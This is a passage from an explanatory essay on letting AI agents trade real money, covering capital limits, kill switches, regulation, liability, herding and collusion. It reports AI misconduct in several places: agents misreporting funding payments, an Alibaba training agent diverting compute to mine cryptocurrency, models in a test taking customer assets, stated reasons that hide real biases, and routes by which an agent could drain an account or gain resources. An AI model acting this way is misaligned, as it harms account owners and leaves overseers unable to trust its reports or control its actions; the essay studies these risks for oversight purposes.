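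Fixed code has no such incentive, but someone still has to supply its numbers. Upshift runs crypto vaults in which an outside manager, called a curator, chooses the strategy. According to Upshift's *Reference smart contract interface*, only a separate operator can send capital to the curator's trading account or pull it back. The operator also enters the value of the positions, and the code limits how far one update can change it. If that limit were 5 percent, two wrong updates could create a false gain of more than 10 percent, and a program that released capital after a 10 percent gain would then add money.

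The agent is the worst candidate for this role. Some DXAP agents reported funding payments they had never received, and an agent that decided whether it had passed its own gate could base that decision on similar errors. It can ask for more capital, but its request should be checked like any other text it produces. It should remain free to reduce its own positions.

### Cutting capital by software, adding it by hand

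One sensible rule is to let software cut an agent's capital immediately but let only a person add to it. The case for this rule depends on how much money is lost by cutting capital wrongly compared with adding it wrongly.

If an agent with $25,000 is expected to earn 5 percent a year, freezing it by mistake for three trading days costs about $15 in expected profit. A broken agent that keeps sending orders for those three days might lose 20 percent, or $5,000. An automatic freeze is therefore worthwhile even if only one alarm in 300 is real.

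Automatic selling is harder to justify. In a market like DX Terminal Pro, with a fee of 2.3 percent per swap, selling the whole account and buying it back would cost about $1,140. Selling would be worthwhile only if at least about one alarm in five were real. With shares that cost ten basis points to sell and ten to buy back, the same round trip would cost only about $50. Software should therefore freeze an agent readily but require stronger evidence before selling in markets where trading is expensive.

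Dark Pool's *On-Chain Layer*, the documentation of a small crypto project, describes a design of this kind. A risk program halts trading when losses reach a set limit and can close every position, but only the owner or a group of signers can restart the vault. The documentation gives no results, so it does not show whether the design works.

The asymmetry can also leave a good agent with too little capital for months, because an ordinary losing streak will often trigger a cut and nobody may get around to reversing it. The owner can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for reviewing each automatic cut, such as two trading days.

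An attacker could also trigger a cut by feeding the program a false price. The damage is limited if the program only freezes the agent, but if the program sells everything, the attacker can buy the holdings cheaply. The program should check a second price source before it sells.

One possible division of the five powers is:

| Power | Private owner | Small fund |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Agent | Agent |
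| Loosening limits | Owner, after a one-day wait | Risk officer, with a written reason |
| Adding capital | Owner, after the agent passes a gate | Two of three committee members |
| Freezing | Owner, software or a trusted deputy | Any committee member, the risk officer or software |
| Withdrawing | Owner, to one approved bank account | Two staff members outside the trading team, to one approved account |

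Tightening a limit should never require a wait or a second signature.

### Slow approval and routine sign-off

The slowness of human approval hardly matters for releases of capital. If an owner takes a week to approve another $20,000 for an agent that earns 5 percent a year, the delay costs about $19 in expected profit.

Waiting for the owner's approval can matter a great deal for individual trades. A share that typically moves 2 percent in a trading day moves about 0.8 percent in an hour. An agent whose edge depends on reacting quickly to news may have no edge left by the time its owner sees the request. Waiting is even more dangerous when the agent is trying to sell a falling position, so the harness should let orders that only reduce a position go through without approval, unless the owner suspects that someone has taken over the agent.

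Frequent approval also becomes routine. If an agent makes 20 requests a day and one order in 500 is wrong, the owner sees a bad order about once every 25 trading days. Few people would still be checking carefully by then. CFA Institute warns of a similar habit in firms, where staff start to assume that a system's output is correct and glance at a dashboard instead of questioning the output.

Owners can avoid some of this by approving fewer, larger decisions. An agent could buy up to $200 of any share on an approved list without asking, but would need approval for a new share, a larger order or more leverage. Each request should show what approval would change, such as the loss if every holding fell 20 percent overnight.

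Approvals can also expire. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance for American brokers, recommends that firms write down why they changed a trading limit and make sure temporary changes revert. An owner who raises an order limit from $200 to $1,000 for one planned purchase could set it to return to $200 that evening. A capital increase could work the same way, with the agent returning to its earlier amount after three months unless the owner renews the approval.

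### Automatic selling at bad prices

If many accounts use the same rule, they may all sell at once. At least ten vaults on DX Terminal Pro sold the same coin within ten minutes in 3,878 episodes. Barton and colleagues counted 438 sales in the largest episode, typically 9.5 seconds apart. The agents chose to make these sales, and automatic demotions did not cause them, but a shared loss limit could produce the same pattern.

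The previous section's rule of thumb for price impact gives a rough estimate of the cost. For the coin in that section's example, one sale of $25,000 costs 0.25 percent. If 100 accounts each sell $25,000 at the same time, the cost rises to 2.5 percent. The real cost could be higher, because buyers often withdraw their offers when prices fall quickly.

Leverage mainly determines how far software can spread out the sales to reduce this cost. An owner who holds shares outright can freeze the agent and decide the next morning what to sell, but with five times leverage, waiting overnight could end in liquidation. Software should first reduce a leveraged position to a size that can be held overnight without being liquidated, and leave the rest to a person.

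A freeze can itself cause losses if it interrupts a two-part trade. Suppose an agent buys $10,000 of one stock and intends to short $10,000 of a similar one, so that if the whole market falls, the gain on the short roughly offsets the loss on the purchase. If the freeze comes between the two orders, the owner is left with an unhedged $10,000 bet on rising prices. The order checks should treat both orders as a single unit, or close the first position if the second order cannot go through.

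### A freeze and a withdrawal, step by step

Freezing an agent stops it from placing new orders, but the owner still has to recover the money from its existing positions. Suppose an account has $2,000 in cash and 50 shares of a company at $60 each, for a total of $5,000. A stop order will sell the shares if the price falls to $54. The agent also has an open order to buy ten shares of another company at $70. The agent then starts behaving strangely, and the owner wants the money back.

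1. **Cut off the agent.** The owner disconnects it at the broker and pauses all its scheduled tasks. Closing the chat window isn't enough, because a schedule may start another run. In Robinhood's employee test, scheduled tasks could run as often as every minute.

2. **Cancel the buy order.** Disconnecting the agent may not do this. Under Robinhood's employee test agreement, disabling the agent blocked new instructions but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. If the buy order fills before the owner cancels it, the account has ten more shares to sell and $700 less in cash.

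3. **Keep the stop order for now.** A kill switch that cancels every open order would also remove this one, leaving the shares without protection. The owner should cancel orders that open positions first and protective orders last.

4. **Check the broker's records.** The owner compares the positions and open orders with those in the harness and saves the logs. The agent's own summary may be wrong.

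5. **Sell the shares.** The owner cancels the stop order, then immediately places an order to sell all 50 shares for at least $59.50. If it fills at that price, the account receives $2,975. If the market has already fallen further, the owner has to accept less or wait.

6. **Withdraw the cash.** American share trades settle one business day later, so money from a Monday sale is normally available on Tuesday. The owner then transfers $4,975 to a bank account, with a login the agent never had.

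Sometimes an order cannot be cancelled. According to Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order*, a customer who orders a fraction of a share outside trading hours cannot cancel the order between 9:20 and 9:30 in the morning, just before the market opens. If a trading halt begins after Robinhood has sent such an order to be filled, the order will go through when the halt ends.

Leverage makes step 5 urgent, because the exchange or broker can still liquidate a position after the owner has frozen the agent. The owner may be asleep or on a flight, so someone else must be able to close positions. Many exchanges offer "reduce-only" orders, which can shrink a position but not open or enlarge one. An owner can let a deputy or a simple program send only these orders and not withdraw money.

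In crypto vaults, what a pause blocks depends on the code. Zellic's security review *Orderly Strategy Vault* (2025) describes a vault in which a pause blocks deposits, withdrawals and claims. This protects the money if an attacker has found a fault in the withdrawal code, but it also stops honest owners from withdrawing. dbook's *Vault Contract* describes a vault in which a pause blocks deposits but leaves withdrawals open. That vault also has an emergency function that cancels up to 80 open orders, collects the refunds and pauses the vault. Owners should find out which kind of pause a vault has before depositing.

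Another method is to disable the agent's key. The TON blockchain has wallets in which the agent and the owner hold separate keys. The owner can withdraw funds, replace the agent's key, or set it to zero to disable it. Disabling the key stops the agent immediately, even if a thief has copied the key, but does not sell any coins the agent has bought.

Selling can cost money too. A DX Terminal Pro vault holding 0.4 ether and coins worth another 0.6 ether would return at most 0.986 ether after the swap fee, and less if the sale pushed the price down.

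### What American rules assign to brokers

The market access rule, which the SEC applied in the Knight Capital case, gives the broker control over the last check before an order reaches an exchange. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. Only the broker can adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The rule applies whether a person or a computer generated the order, so it covers orders from AI agents. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

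The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and be able to justify the amount. It must also reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), the SEC release that adopted the rule, adds that the controls must block trades in securities the customer may not trade.

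These limits protect the broker and the market more than they protect the customer. If a customer with $50,000 in cash lets an agent buy $50,000 of a very risky share, the broker has lent nothing, so its credit limit need not block the order, even though the customer could lose almost all of that money.

The rule has other gaps. Some brokers reach exchanges only through a second broker. The rule then applies to the second broker, whose credit limit covers the first broker as a whole rather than each of its customers. The rule also covers only securities, so it does not apply to futures contracts or to crypto that does not count as a security. An owner's own limit of $200 per order therefore adds to the legal checks, and the rule does not guarantee it.

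FINRA's *GenAI*, the part of its 2026 oversight report that covers AI, creates no new rule for agents. Existing rules, including the duty to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, still apply when a broker uses AI. FINRA lists measures for agents that firms "may wish to consider", such as tracking what an agent does, restricting its actions and deciding where a person should approve them. FINRA does not require a kill switch for agents or a limit on the capital they control.

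FINRA published the report on December 9, 2025, according to Covington's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI* (2025). FINRA cautioned in a follow-up post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, that agents may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. It also used the post, published in January, to ask brokers how they use agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

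FINRA's guidance concerns AI that brokers use, so it fits an agent the broker provides better than one a customer connects from outside. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (July 2026) reported that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission were still building their AI frameworks.

### Kill switches in the EU and the UK

Article 12 of RTS 6, the EU regulation on algorithmic trading, requires investment firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. The British version, published as *Resilience of Trading Systems*, also requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. An owner with several agents needs the same information, because without it the owner may have to stop all of them to stop a faulty one.

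ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can combine switches and procedures instead of using one physical button, as long as a single decision withdraws all orders or any subset of them. Withdrawing only a subset allows the firm to leave protective orders in place. Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, so a firm can comply fully and still have billions of dollars in open positions.

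*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires trading venues to have a kill switch, which must let them cancel a member's orders if, for example, the member's own system cannot cancel them and the member asks the venue to. A firm whose harness has crashed can therefore still stop its orders through the venue. A retail customer is not a member of the exchange and has to go through the broker.

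The EU's legal definition of algorithmic trading includes language-model agents that pick an order's price or size. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that the definition covers trading in which an algorithm automatically determines any aspect of an order beyond where to send it. But RTS 6, which requires a kill switch, binds only investment firms, so a private owner whose agent meets the definition does not have to provide one.

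The main European change in 2026 is a supervisory briefing that ESMA (2026) published on February 26, covering pre-trade checks, governance, testing and outsourced trading systems. The law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that the briefing is not binding, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. A firm that rents its model from another company has good reason to read the part on outsourcing, because it cannot inspect or freeze that model as it could its own code.

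The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed algorithmic trading firms in 2025 and found outdated policies, unclear responsibilities and insufficient testing, according to CFA Institute. A kill switch is of little use if staff do not know who may press it, so a firm should name that person and a deputy, and rehearse a freeze.

### Who bears the loss

Under Robinhood's terms, customers assume all risk for trades by their agents, including trades they did not approve individually. Robinhood also warns that agents may be hard to stop in real time, and makes customers responsible for monitoring them. It states on its product page that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents.

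That last disclaimer is more convincing for an outside agent than for one in Robinhood's app. A customer who connects Claude chooses the model and much of the harness. In the app, Robinhood selects the available models and runs the tools and the connection to the account. In the employee agreement, Robinhood acknowledged operating this platform but said the outside model generated the agent's output.

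Robinhood argues that hosting agents is not financial advice and compares the agents' suggestions to those a customer might get from the internet or a friend. The comparison works reasonably well when the customer reads a suggestion and then follows it, but less well when the agent chooses a share and buys it overnight through Robinhood's own tools. Roberts reports that legal liability remains unclear.

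The cause of a loss may also matter. If a model misreads "$200" as "$800" and the broker executes the order correctly, the terms clearly favor the broker. If the customer has set a $200 limit in the app and Robinhood's software does not enforce it, the customer has a stronger complaint, because the broker's own control failed. Saved settings and logs would be important evidence. A contract with the customer also does not release a broker from its duties under the market access rule.

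Customers may also have to answer for illegal trades. The employee agreement made testers responsible for any market manipulation by the agent, whether or not they intended it. For example, two agents with the same owner could trade with each other and create a false impression of demand. An owner who runs several agents should have the harness block trades between them.

Professional managers are less able to pass losses on. An American investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' interest. CFA Institute says its code of conduct requires members to have a reasonable basis for their investment actions, whether a person or a machine starts the trade. If nobody can explain each trade, the manager must be able to explain why the agent's limits, tests and supervision were adequate.

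The same loss can therefore have different consequences. If an agent loses 30 percent of a Robinhood customer's account, the customer will probably bear the loss. If an agent at an advisory firm loses 30 percent of a client's money, the firm may have to show why it gave the agent that much money, who raised its limits and why nobody froze it earlier. The loss alone would not prove a breach, because careful managers lose money too.

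### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

Companies that supply the models also set conditions. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including financial activities and credit, without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 treats investment advice to consumers as a high-risk use. It requires that a qualified professional review the advice before it reaches the consumer and that the business disclose its use of AI. Either policy may have changed since.

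It is unclear how these conditions apply to someone who lets an agent trade their own account. A $200 share purchase may not be a high-stakes decision, and the owner's instructions may count as human involvement. Trades are reviewed beforehand only if approvals are on, and then by the customer, who is rarely a qualified professional. OpenAI and Anthropic both supply models for Robinhood's in-app agents, so presumably they either consider that service acceptable or have agreed separate terms.

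These policies let the model's supplier suspend an owner's access for a suspected violation, but do not compensate the owner for losses. A suspension freezes the agent's trading, as an outage would. Its positions stay open, and any exit that depended on the model's next decision will not happen. An owner should therefore be able to see and close every position without the model, and should practice doing so while the account is still small.

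## Should AI agents manage real money at all?

Letting an agent trade is easiest to defend when people risk their own money and can afford to lose it. It is harder to defend with clients' money, and hardest with pension money, because the people who would bear the losses usually didn't choose the agent. Many of those arguing publicly about the question have a financial interest in it. Brokers earn money from trading, Apoorva Mehta runs an AI hedge fund, and even the founder of Nof1, who is skeptical, sells tools for building agents.

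### Owners risking their own money

Vlad Tenev of Robinhood argues from consent, pointing out that customers have to choose to fund an agent account. Americans are already allowed to buy options and memecoins by hand, so it would be odd to forbid them to use an agent that buys $200 of Ford shares. The damage is also small for a typical account of $1,700, whose owner would lose $850 if it fell by half.

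Consent means less if owners don't know the odds, and critics worry most about inexperienced users. Those users mostly see success stories. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times describes Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old content creator whose agent looks for large, aggressive options trades and joins them. His account grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. One trade in two options on the chip maker Micron returned over 500 percent. If those two contracts cost $1,000, the trade earned the account's entire $5,000 gain.

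Ahrens and the two other users in the article said they had no major losses. But people who lost their deposit in the first month are less likely to still be running an agent when a reporter looks for users to interview. A broker could correct the impression that major losses are rare by showing customers the median result of its agent accounts before they fund one. In DX Terminal Pro, the median would have been a loss of about half.

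### Tools that only funds had

Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader who now researches AI and financial markets, told the Journal that agents are "a real breakthrough" for individual investors, but that investors should use them at their own risk. Professional firms have long had software that searches data for signals and trades on them automatically. Individuals can now get something similar by describing it in plain English.

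Neil McDonald, who runs the broker Moomoo in the United States, calls such customers "mini hedge funds". He estimates that agents could execute about 20 percent of Moomoo's trading volume by the end of 2026. Agent accounts could reach that share with only 1 percent of customers' assets if they traded 25 times as much per dollar as other accounts.

Mehta applies this argument to professional investing. He told Bloomberg, in the report carried by News India Times, that people "can only track so many opportunities at once" and make only so many good decisions. Thousands of agents can read far more company reports than ten analysts.

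Reading more is useful only if it leads to better trades. Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, argued in late 2025 that generative AI was not helping hedge funds beat the market. If it didn't help funds with expensive data and fast execution, it is even less likely to help a retail customer. Griffin said this before the 2026 models came out, so his view may have changed.

In Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says language models are good at research and at picking the right tools, but can't judge how much each piece of information matters, such as an analyst's rating or a director's share sale. He says they also trade too often and at the wrong times. He still thinks a good enough harness could give a model a chance.

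The Journal also cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which researchers asked AI models for a general investment strategy. The models recommended narrow portfolios of expensive shares in companies that get heavy media coverage. The portfolios did not appear to do better than passive benchmarks.

Most human fund managers also fail to beat the market, so supporters can reply that the same objection would rule them out. But that is a reason to prefer an index fund to either. Whether an agent is an improvement depends on what the owner would otherwise do with the money. An agent with well-chosen limits might lose less than an owner who buys options on a hunch, but anyone who would have bought an index fund is giving up a cheap and reliable alternative.

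### Following rules without fatigue

Angel Gutierrez, a full-time options trader, built an agent that scores his contracts to decide when to sell. He told the Journal it is "a software version of me with no emotions". Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father, uses one Claude agent to look for promising investments, another to check his open positions before the close each day, and a third to write a weekly report. Few people with a job and children would do all of that by hand every week.

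The argument works well for monitoring and less well for decisions. An agent has no fear, but it can still trade like a frightened person. In Wang's backtests, agents sold most of their stocks during the 2020 crash and then missed most of the recovery. Agents can also make different trades when run repeatedly on the same situation, as the DX Research Group found with its Qwen models.

An owner who wants a rule followed exactly can ask an agent to write it as ordinary code, test the code, and let it place the trades. This gives people who can't program most of the benefit, and the rule will not change from day to day.

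### Explaining a decision

FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, but it did not conclude that brokers should avoid agents.

Mehta sees explanation as an advantage of AI, because even an exceptional investor's process is "locked inside their mind". An agent does leave a much better record than a person, since the harness can save every prompt, every tool result and every reason the model wrote down.

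But the reason an agent writes down for a trade may not be the real one. Barton and colleagues describe MEMEbench, a test that rebuilt live trading situations and swapped the names of the coins while keeping the market data. Across 18,560 runs and 383 names, the models picked coins named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data, so an owner who read only the explanations would not have noticed the preference.

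Human traders also give reasons that are not the real ones, but one hidden bias in a popular model can affect thousands of accounts at once. However, researchers can show an agent the same situation hundreds of times under different names, which they can't do with a human trader. Agents are therefore easier to experiment on, even if their explanations are no more reliable.

A risk check can also work without an explanation. Barton and colleagues trained a small program to read each DXAP order together with the information the agent had seen. When it flagged the riskiest 10 percent of positions, it caught 71 of 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a check based on 25 ordinary measurements. The program added nothing until it read the order, so it could screen orders but not warn of dangerous situations in advance. The group considers the result provisional.

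### What only live trading can reveal

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas, describes research on AI agents whose backtests showed gains of up to thousands of percent. These returns collapsed once the tests moved past the end of the model's training data. The best agents lost at least half of their performance, and many lost nearly all of it. Sury wants investors in AI trading companies to take this as a warning. The results also support live testing, because without it the backtests would have looked convincing.

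However, agents can be tested on live prices without real money, and a $1,000 pilot can reveal most of what paper trading misses. A pilot that small cannot show how thousands of agents affect each other and everyone else in the market. Finding that out would expose people to risk without their consent.

### Thousands of agents making the same trade

Aldridge worries that agents reading the same public data will crowd into the same positions. Professionals have done this without language models. In 2007, several quantitative funds rushed to sell at the same time and suffered deep losses.

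DX Terminal Pro shows how quickly agents can crowd into the same trade. Within one hour, 1,544 of its 3,454 active vaults, or 45 percent, bought a coin called FEET, with up to 441 purchases a minute. The agents could not communicate, but each purchase raised the volume and momentum shown in other agents' prompts, which encouraged more buying.

The vaults also sold in bursts. The 3,878 selling cascades mentioned earlier each had at least ten sales of one coin in ten minutes, but some would have happened by chance. The system recorded about 300,000 actions on the blockchain. If half of them were sales, spread evenly over 12 coins and 21 days, each coin would have had about four sales every ten minutes. Random timing would have produced ten or more sales in roughly 370 of the 36,000 ten-minute periods. The actual count is about ten times higher. Busy hours explain part of that gap, and the group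 does not claim to have isolated a single cause.

The vaults' holdings also became more alike. The average overlap between two vaults, which is the number of coins both held divided by the number held by at least one, rose from 0.30 to 0.47. For example, two vaults that each hold four coins and have two in common score 2/6, or 0.33. Some of the increase was probably unavoidable, because the organizers eliminated coins during the run and left the vaults fewer to choose from.

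Of all trades, 92.9 percent fell in five-minute windows in which agents both bought and sold the same coin. This shows that one model can produce opposite trades when it works from different mandates and holdings. But the figure is also compatible with strong herding, because a window counts as two-sided even if it contains one purchase and 400 sales. If each of 30 trades in a window had a 90 percent chance of being a sale, the window would still contain at least one purchase 96 percent of the time.

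In laboratory versions of classic herding experiments, language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their private information. That is reassuring only if agents have private information, because two agents with the same model and data can make the same trade without imitating each other.

For now, agents manage too little money to move the whole stock market. The $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts is a small fraction of one percent of the hundreds of billions of dollars in shares that Americans trade each day. But agents could move the share price of a small company. If a tenth of the $250 million went into a stock with a daily volume of $20 million, the purchases would exceed a full day's trading.

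### Sarah Breeden's warning

In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She said trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

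Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes. One of two alternatives she raised is to build public policy objectives into agents' goals. This could conflict with an owner's interests, since an agent that tried to protect the market by not selling in a crash might leave its owner with a larger loss.

The other is a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. If the switch stopped only agents, it would remove buyers as well as sellers, and prices might fall further. Exchanges would also need to know which orders come from agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

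In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, added that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one works as intended. It still considers their use in systemically important functions limited. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, supports that view:

| How financial firms use agents | Share of respondents |
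|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover agents of every kind in financial firms, so the share that lets agents trade freely is probably smaller still.

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the same committee, has been warning about AI trading since 2024. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that he told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. The two statements are compatible because the first was about current use and the second about what agents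 could do.

Members of that parliamentary committee said in January that the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

Better evidence may come from a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building it with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). According to BIS's *Project Logos*, the researchers will compare these models with simple rule-based traders and look for what makes the language models behave alike. If small differences in prompts or data are enough to prevent herding, brokers could easily require them. Herding caused by a shared model would be harder to fix, because a few companies supply most of the models.

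### Collusion without an agreement

Traders collude when they hold back from competing so that they all earn more. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and for simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares.

| What they do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 each | $106.67 | $1,111 |
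| Both hold back | 250 each | $105 | $1,250 |
| One holds back, the other does not | 250 and 375 | $106.25 | $938 and $1,406 |

Both traders earn more if they both limit their buying, but each is tempted to buy more than the other expects. When they do limit it, sellers receive less and the price stays further from the share's true value.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put simple learning algorithms into a simulated market as informed traders to see whether they would reach the outcome in the second row on their own. The algorithms earned profits above the competitive level without communicating or being told to cooperate. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid.

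This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading, an algorithm could infer from the price that a rival had traded too much. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously in normal times and aggressively after a price that suggested overtrading. With more random trading, they could no longer detect overtrading from prices, but they still traded cautiously because of an error in how they learned. An algorithm that lost money on a large order through bad luck stopped placing large orders, so it never found out that they were profitable. If it overestimated the profit from small orders, it placed more of them and corrected its estimate. All the algorithms gave up on large orders too early, and each one's caution raised the others' profits.

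These algorithms use Q-learning, a method that starts with no knowledge and estimates the value of each action by trading an enormous number of times. A language model starts with knowledge from its training text and normally does not change its parameters while it trades. The second route to collusion therefore does not directly apply to language models, although an agent that writes "avoid large orders" in its notes after one bad day could make a similar mistake. In simulations of investors withdrawing from a fund, Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, while language-model investors differed in their beliefs and coordinated less well.

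The first route may be easier for language models, because their training data includes accounts of price wars and cartels. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) found that models setting prices in a simulated product market soon charged more than the competitive price, again without instructions to collude. That market had only a few sellers, who could see each other's prices, whereas a stock market has many anonymous traders, any of whom can undermine the collusion by buying more.

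No such collusion appears in the published records of live agents. The rush into FEET was closer to the opposite, since colluding buyers would have bought less.

### Money as a way to gain other resources

Safety researchers have a different concern, which applies even to an agent that trades well. Money could help an AI system pursue almost any goal, because it buys computing power, data and human labor. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to acquire resources for this reason. An agent with a brokerage account already has some of the means to do so.

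The evidence is strong for some parts of this concern and absent for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents can carry out financial transactions | Measured, and in everyday use |
| Agents can rent computing power | Measured in tests |
| An agent has diverted computing power without instructions | Reported from one company's training run |
| A trading agent would secretly use its profits to run copies of itself | Conjecture |

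Barton and colleagues tested whether models could correctly construct a trade on the Ethereum blockchain. Claude 4 did so 87 percent of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 did so 96 percent of the time in March 2026. The rate rose to 99.9 percent with the group's harness.

The UK's AI Security Institute published a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. The models tested could often rent servers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies of themselves that would keep running. Newer models can probably do more.

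The third claim comes from Alibaba researchers, who reported that an agent they were training used some of their computing capacity to mine cryptocurrency, which its task did not call for. The incident shows that an agent can take resources nobody assigned to it, but not that this agent had a lasting plan to accumulate them.

The sums in retail accounts are also small. If a high-end AI chip rents for $3 an hour, $1,700 covers one chip for about 24 days, or the eight chips a large model might need for about three. The concern is more serious for an agent that controls $100 million.

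A trade-only account removes an agent's most direct route to computing power, which is paying for it. In DX Terminal Pro, the agent could only swap coins within its vault, so it could not pay a cloud company. Buying a coin that entitles the holder to computing power would not have helped, because the agent would have had to send the coin to someone to use it.

A broker's limit on withdrawals leaves three routes open to the agent. It could drain the account, as a thief could, by deliberately overpaying in trades with another account that it controls. It would first have to open that other account, and limiting its trades to a list of large, heavily traded shares would make overpaying much harder. The agent may also have access to a credit card, since a Robinhood customer, for example, can connect the same assistant to the company's credit card for agents. Or it may have access to a browser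 in which the owner is logged in to a cloud service.

The last route is persuasion, where an agent tells its owner that it needs a $200 data feed or a more expensive model, and the owner may pay. The request may well be sensible, so the owner should judge it like any other expense, by whether the purchase would improve the agent's trades enough to cover its cost.

### Own money, clients' money and pension money

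The owner of a small account chooses the agent, watches it and bears any losses. Such an account can harm others mainly through crowding, when many agents make the same trades. Brokers and exchanges can see crowding develop, but a single owner can't. This is a reason to limit the total size of agent trading in small-company shares, but not to stop people from risking $1,000.

Retirement savings are different, even when the owner risks only their own money, because losses are harder to replace. Edsman hopes agents will one day let his 57-year-old mother make some extra money in retirement. If someone her age lost half their savings, the rest would have to grow by 7.2 percent a year for ten years to recover the loss. A younger person who loses money in a $1,700 account can replace it from wages.

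When a manager chooses an agent to trade clients' money, the clients bear the losses. A manager who takes a fifth of the profits earns $2,000 when a $100,000 account gains 10 percent, and pays nothing back when it loses 10 percent. The manager therefore has a reason to give an agent more freedom than a client would. Clients can accept this arrangement if they know what the agent is allowed to do and how it has performed.

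An agent that controls clients' money might also misuse it. *Chat Bankman-Fried* describes a test in which older language models each played the chief executive of a financial firm that could take customers' assets to pay its own debts. The models differed widely in how likely they were to do this. They responded to changes in regulation and in expected profits as economic theory predicts, but not to changes in corporate governance. A client should therefore not rely on the agent's instructions to keep the money safe. A separate bank or custodian should hold it, and the agent should not be able to withdraw it.

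Members of a pension fund often can't choose the manager or leave when they are unhappy with the results. The fund itself has little to gain from adopting agents early. Suppose a $10 billion fund gave $10 million to agents. If they beat the index by 5 percentage points, the fund would earn an extra $500,000, or 0.005 percent of its assets. If they lost half the money, the fund would lose 0.05 percent. The fund could afford a trial of this size but would gain almost nothing from it as an investment, and it could learn many of the same lessons from others who test agents with their own money.

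To make a real difference to pensions, the fund would have to give agents billions. Orders that large would move prices, so the agents' record with $10 million would be weak evidence of how they would perform. If several large funds used the same model, they might all try to sell at once. For now, a pension fund can have agents do research and leave the trades to people, as Breeden says most trading firms do.
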